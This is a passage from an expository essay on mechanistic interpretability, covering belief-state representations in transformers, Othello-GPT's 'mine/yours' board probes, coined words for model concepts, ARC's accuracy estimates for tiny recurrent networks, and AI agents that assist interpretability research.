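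A network could handle three objects in a fixed number of layers by tracking the parity and a running count modulo 3, but Li and colleagues found no model that did the whole calculation this way. Computer scientists believe that no method with a fixed number of layers exists for five objects. An interpreter who expected networks to learn the known algorithm that needs the fewest layers would therefore have been right about five objects but wrong about three.

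### Beliefs about a hidden process

Many sequences depend on something the observer can't see. The textbook model of this is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. To predict it well, an observer should keep a probability for each hidden state and update the probabilities with Bayes' rule after every symbol. If $\eta$ is the row of probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ gives the chance of each move that emits symbol $x$, the update is

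$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose an observer joins at an unknown point and sees a 1. Beforehand, the chance of seeing the fixed 1 was 1/3, and the chance of seeing a random bit that came up 1 was 1/6. The fixed 1 is therefore twice as likely, so the next symbol is the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next symbol is a 0, it is equally likely to be the random bit or the fixed 0. An observer who sees a 0 and then a 1 knows the position in the cycle, because a random 0 would have been followed by another 0, so the 0 must have been the fixed one.

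| Seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that next is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three rows give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the symbol after that. A network that stored only its prediction for the next symbol would lose information it needs one step later.

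When a process has three hidden states, each belief about the current state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. In the Mess3 process, the update after each of the three symbols maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside it. Repeated updates produce copies within copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression to find this fractal in a two-dimensional subspace of its 64-dimensional residual stream. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but it collapsed to a point when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

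For Mess3, the beliefs are a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities, and vice versa, so a network that tracked only those probabilities would contain the same fractal. A better test is a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ, because many different beliefs about its state lead to the same next-symbol prediction. For this process, distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variance in distances between their representations in the network, while distances between next-symbol predictions explained 31%. The beliefs could be read only from all the layers together. A hand-built transformer predicts this process perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs, so such a representation was not inevitable.

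### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule works through a sequence one symbol at a time, whereas attention reads all the earlier symbols at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 first approximates Bayes' rule by adding up a separate correction for each symbol, with smaller corrections for older symbols.

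Suppose each symbol matches the current hidden state 60% of the time, and the state moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. The matrix of moves between states then has an eigenvalue of $1-3(0.15)=0.55$, so evidence from $n$ steps back should count for $0.55^n$ as much as new evidence. After the first symbol alone, the belief is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a correction of (0.27, −0.13, −0.13) to the starting point of one third each. If the second symbol comes next, we get

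$$\big(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\big)+0.55\,(0.27,-0.13,-0.13)+(-0.13,0.27,-0.13)\approx(0.35,\,0.53,\,0.13).$$

The exact answer from Bayes' rule is (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). In the trained network, attention did decay at this rate, and the activations after attention formed a different fractal, close to the one the approximation predicts. The MLP then transformed it into the correct shape, but nobody has fully described how.

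The theory also predicted that some processes would need more than one attention head. If the chance of moving to each of the other states is above 1/3, the eigenvalue is negative, and the correction from a symbol should alternate in sign with its distance. One head should not be enough to produce this pattern, because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did predict these processes worse, and networks with two heads divided the positive and negative corrections between them. This is stronger evidence than a good regression fit, because it ties a property of the data to the number of heads the network needs.

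### Beliefs without a classical model

A short vector and one matrix per symbol can exactly generate some processes that no finite-state hidden Markov model can. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and recurrent networks on two such processes. For one, the vector describes the state of a single qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, and the beliefs fill a disc instead of a triangle. The other has no finite quantum model either.

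In both cases the similarities between beliefs in the networks matched the theory with an R² of at least 0.99, while classical approximations based on the last three symbols gave an R² between 0.36 and 0.56. The update is still to multiply by a matrix and then rescale, and nothing physically quantum happens in the networks. But the entries of the vector no longer have to be probabilities of hidden states. An interpreter who assumed they were would have found a poor fit and might have concluded that the networks had learned the processes badly.

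### From toy processes to language models

A realistic text has many hidden causes, and tracking every combination of them soon becomes impossible. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), the training data combined five independent processes into a single stream of tokens. Beliefs about each process form a three-dimensional vector, so beliefs about all the combinations would vary in $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, while separate beliefs about each process need only $5\times2=10$. The trained transformer used about 11, with the processes in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When the researchers added noise that made separate tracking less accurate, the networks still began with about ten dimensions, and the number grew only later in training.

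In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this to agents that respond to one another. When they replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. So the network uses these subspaces, at least for that pair of agents. They could not steer some other processes in this way.

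Pretrained language models seem to form similar beliefs about processes that first appear in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Writing a different belief into the later layers moved the models' predictions towards those implied by that belief, but writing in a random belief did not.

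However, the researchers chose processes that the models predicted well, and for Mess3 the probes again could not separate beliefs from next-symbol predictions. In two of the other three families, the activations contained more information about the beliefs than next-symbol predictions could supply. It is still unclear whether a model uses this extra information to predict later symbols. Qwen3.5-9B, the main model studied, typically predicted only as accurately as a method that uses the last three to five symbols, so it does not make good use of everything a probe can read.

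### Familiar tools in unfamiliar places

These three cases mostly use linear algebra from earlier examples. When a graph is a single ring, its Laplacian's eigenvectors are the sines and cosines that the clock networks use, so waves are a special case of the graph spectrum. An eigenvalue also sets how fast attention decays in Mess3, and parity is one of the irreps of the shuffles.

Two ideas come from outside the mathematics of waves and groups. Combining shuffles in pairs requires only associativity, so it would work equally well for operations that can't be undone, which don't form a group. Bayesian updating comes from probability theory. Both ideas are standard, and the harder part was deciding to apply them to the edges of a graph rather than its nodes, or to an observer's beliefs rather than the hidden states.

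An interpreter without these ideas would have missed more in some cases than in others. Without the line graph, they could still have reported that nearby edges have similar embeddings and that some heads attend to the two ends of the route, which is most of what the evidence supports. Without parity, they would have seen some models give the right arrangement a probability of one third partway through, and might have taken this for a vague guess when the model had ruled out exactly half the arrangements. Without belief states, they would probably have trained a probe for the current hidden state, found that it was often wrong, and blamed the network for uncertainty that even a perfect observer would have.

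## What to do when no known description fits

Sometimes an interpreter tries every description they know and none fits the network. The interpreter may have missed a good description because they lack the right idea or are looking for the wrong quantity. Or the network's computation may have no short description.

These two failures are hard to tell apart. Finding a short description shows that one exists, but there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that produces a given output, so nobody can routinely confirm that no short description exists. Failed attempts are some evidence that none exists, but the evidence is weak while obvious alternatives remain untried.

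### The wrong labels for an Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer, Othello-GPT, that learned to continue lists of legal moves. It saw only the names of squares, such as A4, not the board or the rules. Non-linear probes could be trained to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes did this badly.

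Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and changed the labels. Instead of black and white, they used "mine" for discs of the player whose turn it is and "yours" for the other player's. The best results from any layer were:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
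| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The new labels suit the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once discs are labelled "mine" or "yours". To see why the old labels failed, let $m$ be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when $mt = 1$, so the black cases are $(m,t) = (1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the white cases are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both colours average to $(0,0)$, so a linear probe trained in the usual way can only guess between them. A non-linear probe can multiply $m$ by $t$. Over a whole game, a little under half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would score about 73%, close to the 75% in the table.

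To check that the network uses this information, Nanda and colleagues edited its internal representation of the board. They added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations in every layer, which should turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. The right labels also made other parts of the network readable. For example, some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

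The account is incomplete. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves correctly before the layer where a probe can first read the whole board correctly. Editing the network's board representation still changes its predictions in these late positions, so the network seems to use both that representation and a second method. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the second method may combine simple facts, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's discs, but they did not identify it.

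### New words for a network's concepts

The first researchers had not tried "mine" and "yours", but these are ordinary words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) consider networks whose concepts have no human name. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and nobody has identified the general idea behind it, if there was one. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for such concepts.

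A new word can also prevent a misreading. OpenAI researchers once named a unit the "sentiment neuron" because its activation roughly tracked whether text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would use a new word for what the unit tracks, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined.

They tested the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a new token to its vocabulary, used it in prompts, and trained only the new token's embedding to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones.

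One token was meant to control the length of responses. It replaced "ensure" in requests such as one for a response of 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the length limits on the test instructions when they used "ensure", but it met them much more often when they used the new token.

Another token stood for diversity. Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Ten random guesses would include a given number with probability $1 - (8/9)^{10} = 69\%$, but Gemma chose 5 and 7 so often that even 100 of its guesses would include the number only about 20% of the time. The new token made its guesses much more varied.

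Both of these words teach the model a concept that people already have. A third word instead names a concept of the model's own. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a token to capture whatever distinguished the high-scoring ones from the low-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused to give a recipe, although the training had not included the negated word. Scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "good" and 3.2 for "not good". Gemma tends to give 4 anyway, so the clearer effect is the drop in score with the negated word.

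At first, a word like this is only a label. Its embedding is a list of numbers, from which a reader cannot tell what the concept is or how the network computes it, and Hewitt and colleagues agree that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it. The label does make experiments easier, because people can combine it with other words and observe the result. But the tiramisu experiment's main finding, that Gemma scores refusals low, was already visible in the scores. A new word explains something only if readers can draw conclusions from its meaning. Wu and colleagues found an example in networks that compose shuffles, which they described using ρ-sets. That term was also new to interpreters, but it came with a definition, from which they could derive why the network produces the right answer and how many neurons a complete circuit needs.

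People can sometimes learn a machine's concepts directly. Hewitt and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Lisa Schut and others searched AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human player, for concepts that went beyond existing human knowledge. They succeeded in teaching these concepts to four top grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title in classical or blitz chess. The study shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts that are new to them. It can't show how many are out of reach, because the researchers looked for concepts they could teach, and their students were among the best players in the world. A player can also know when a concept applies in a game without knowing how AlphaZero's weights compute it.

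### Estimating accuracy from the weights

The second failure, a network with no short description, is easiest to study in networks so small that size is no excuse. The AlgZoo collection contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. With $h_t$ for the hidden state after $t$ numbers, starting from zero, they compute

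$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{hh}h_t + W_{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{logits} = W_{oh}h_n.$$

| Numbers in the list | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% |

ARC tests an explanation by using it to deduce an estimate of the network's accuracy from the weights, without running the network on examples and counting its mistakes. A good explanation should give an estimate at least as accurate as counting does for the same amount of computing.

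The smallest network shows how this works. For a list of two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that always finds it:

$$W_{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

After the first number, the two neurons hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $x_0$, whatever its sign, so the next step produces $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$, and the logits are $x_1-x_0$ and $x_0-x_1$. If the list is 3, 5, the neurons go from (3, 0) to (2, 0), the logits are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

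The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy values. The difference between its logits has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with different coefficients in different regions of the plane. In four regions, the larger coefficient is on the side that guarantees the right answer. In the two regions around the line $x_0=x_1$, the coefficients should be equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore switches its answer slightly to one side of the line. The test inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution, so the point $(x_0,x_1)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction. The directions that give a wrong answer span about 1/2,048 of a radian in total, out of a full circle of $2\pi$ radians, so the error rate should be

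$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2{,}048}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to match it.

ARC also applies a stricter test, called surprise accounting, which counts in bits how many coincidences an explanation relies on. A check that had an even chance of failing adds one bit, so an explanation that is just a long list of separate facts scores badly. In the smallest network, the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the four easy regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for about 22, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the amount of selection training did to produce it, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

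Checking one region at a time soon becomes impossible, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, ARC saved work by grouping regions that are nearly mirror images of each other. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling.

### What a partial reading leaves out

With ten numbers in the list, ARC looked for meaningful neurons instead. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, hardly depend on the rest of the network. When the next number $x$ arrives, they become roughly

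$$h_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2+h_4), \qquad h_4' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-h_2-h_4).$$

Suppose the two neurons add up to $M$, the largest number so far. When the network reads the next number, $x$, the first neuron becomes $M$ and the second becomes the amount by which $x$ exceeds $M$, or 0 if it doesn't, so they now add up to the new maximum. For the list 1, 4, 2, their values are (0, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 0).

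Three other neurons compare the latest number with a maximum. Two of these maxima leave out one particular recent number, which is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. ARC extended this idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 hidden neurons, and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't be a copy of it. Most of the eleven neurons that ARC has not explained have too many connections to read in the same way. ARC's descriptions of the other five are approximate, and it has no good way to work out how much the approximations affect accuracy.

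One commenter on ARC's post has since fitted the activations of four neurons with a formula that uses only the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest arrived. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance, though only about 95% for some subsets of the data. Another commenter, Martin Keane, described a "phase wheel", in which the hidden state follows a spiral as time passes and the output weights convert its angle into a position in the list. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, distinguishes the second-largest number from the largest. The spiral alone would be weak evidence, like the helix for line breaks in Llama, but Keane also describes how the output weights use it.

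Keane also found that setting every input except the two largest to zero raised the accuracy to 100%. The network's mistakes must therefore come from interference by the eight smaller numbers. A description that mentions only the two largest can fit most of the activations without explaining why the network is wrong on 4.7% of lists. When someone in the thread asked for an estimate of the accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights, Keane replied with an analysis of which ReLUs are active at each step. This analysis reduces the later steps to products of matrices in which two or three directions matter most, but Keane was unsure whether it met the request.

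ARC's later paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* takes a different approach, passing an approximate probability distribution through a network instead of individual inputs. For example, if a neuron's input follows a standard normal distribution, its average output after a ReLU can be calculated without sampling as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. For wide networks, this method gives much better estimates than sampling, and ARC has since launched a public contest to improve them. However, these networks have random weights and so contain no learned algorithm, and the results do not solve the problem of the 432-parameter network.

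The parts of that network explained so far all use familiar ideas, such as a running maximum, so the rest may turn out to be readable too. But there are only 432 numbers to compress, which leaves little room for an explanation to be shorter than the numbers themselves.

### Whether learned algorithms have to be understandable

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the hope that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. The strong version covers everything important for a system's behaviour, and the weak version covers most of it. Networks might instead rely on "alien concepts", which people could not grasp even with good explanations and plenty of time.

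They offer no argument that the principle is true. They claim the field needs it, because researchers can't explain a model to people if most of what matters in it is beyond human understanding. That need is a reason to investigate the principle, but it isn't evidence for it. They also draw an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps a person with enough time, notes and tools could similarly understand any intelligence of a comparable kind.

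Another part of their paper begins a better argument. A network that does well on new data must have learned regularities in its training data, and regularities make a short description possible. Most strings of bits have no regularities, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few shorter strings to represent them all. A network that generalises is unlike a typical string, so at least part of what it does should be compressible.

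But a short description may still be hard for people to understand. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. The analogy with computers has a similar weakness. A person with enough paper could carry out every multiplication a language model performs on one input, and the record would prove what the model outputs for that input without making its behaviour any clearer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require an explanation to be readable and its length to grow more slowly than the number of parameters. Nobody has shown that trained networks generally have such explanations.

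The principle is also hard to refute in its present form. It applies only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. If every attempt to interpret a network failed, a defender of the principle could say the network belonged to a different class. The weak version is easier to believe, because it allows for networks that combine a readable algorithm with memorised answers or many small rules.

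### When AI systems do the reading

If explanations exist but people are too slow to find them, software might find them instead. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automatically converted trained recurrent networks into Python programs that people can read and run. Their method first turns the network into a finite state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them, and then looks for formulas that reproduce the rules. It solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 for which GPT-4 could not write a correct program.

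Language models can do more open-ended work. Gordon (2024), in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, reported that agents developed at MIT could infer the general structure of an unknown function but needed to get better at capturing local details. Later agents plan and run experiments on their own. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes an agent that the company asked to find interesting features in Evo 2, a model of genomes. The agent found a feature linked to ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Goodfire's researchers could easily judge this result because people had already discovered the same feature.

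A new discovery is harder to adopt. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Anthropic's Claude developed a version of the sparse autoencoder, a common kind of feature dictionary, that refines its estimate of the active features over several passes. The human author was surprised that this worked with such simple training. In follow-up experiments, most changes to the formula made the results worse. The author therefore had a better tool before being able to fully explain why it was better.

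AI agents can remove much of the human limit on searching for explanations, but people still have to understand what the agents find. An experiment with human participants suggests that the hard part is forming a correct mental model of an algorithm. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) compared participants' mental models with how the algorithm really worked. Those with a complete match predicted the algorithm's behaviour with 97.5% accuracy, and those with a close match reached 90%, but most participants never arrived at the right model. Among participants who saw algorithms that met the paper's three criteria (available, compact and aligned), 61% had a close or complete match, compared with fewer than 1% of the others.

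An agent that supplied the right mental model would spare people the step they find hardest, if they could understand the model. But the same experiment found that many participants predicted well with a partly or completely wrong model, so people can predict an algorithm's behavior correctly without understanding it.

Agents can also produce plausible explanations faster than people can check them. Interventions on new inputs can expose some mistakes, and a compact proof can guarantee a network's accuracy even if nobody follows the interpretation behind it. These checks let people rely on an explanation without understanding it, which may be enough for an engineer but not for someone who wants to learn the algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, discusses automated interpretability, guardrails for it, and ways to combine it with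 human analysis.

### Changing the target, accepting an error or stopping

An interpreter whose description doesn't fit should usually change the target variable first, because this takes little work. If a non-linear probe does much better than a linear one, that strongly suggests the network stores simpler quantities from which the target can be calculated. Splitting the data may reveal them. In Othello-GPT, a linear probe for black and white trained only on positions where black was to move would have worked on those positions and given reversed answers on the rest, which points to "mine" and "yours" as the stored quantities. An interpreter can also try differences instead of totals, another ordering of the inputs, and other tokens. The early probes for line breaking failed partly because researchers looked for mixed quantities in the wrong places. A probe on an untrained network is a useful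 control. In Othello-GPT, such a probe never got above 37% accuracy, so the success of the probes on the trained network was not due to the probes learning the board themselves.

If no choice of variable gives a complete description, a partial one may still be good enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. The purpose of the description determines both the scale and how to measure the error. Someone who wants to edit the board in Othello-GPT needs to know that the edits leave about 0.1 errors per position. A formula that explains 99.2% of the variance in four neurons of the 432-parameter network is little help in estimating how often that network fails. A partial description should also list the inputs on which it is known to fail, such as the late positions in Othello.

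There can also be good reasons to stop looking for a description. In February 2023, the researcher Stephen Casper challenged others to recover a secret function from a transformer he had trained on the function's outputs. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023), worked out how the network assigns its labels, but argued that it had never learned the secret function, so the function could not be found inside it. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Casper accepted this argument and marked the challenge as solved, with an asterisk.

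Interpreters usually stop without such an argument, only because continuing would take too much work. They should then record which variables, bases and layers they tried, so that others can start somewhere else. Anyone who wanted the explanation to decide whether to rely on the network will have to use tests of its behavior instead.
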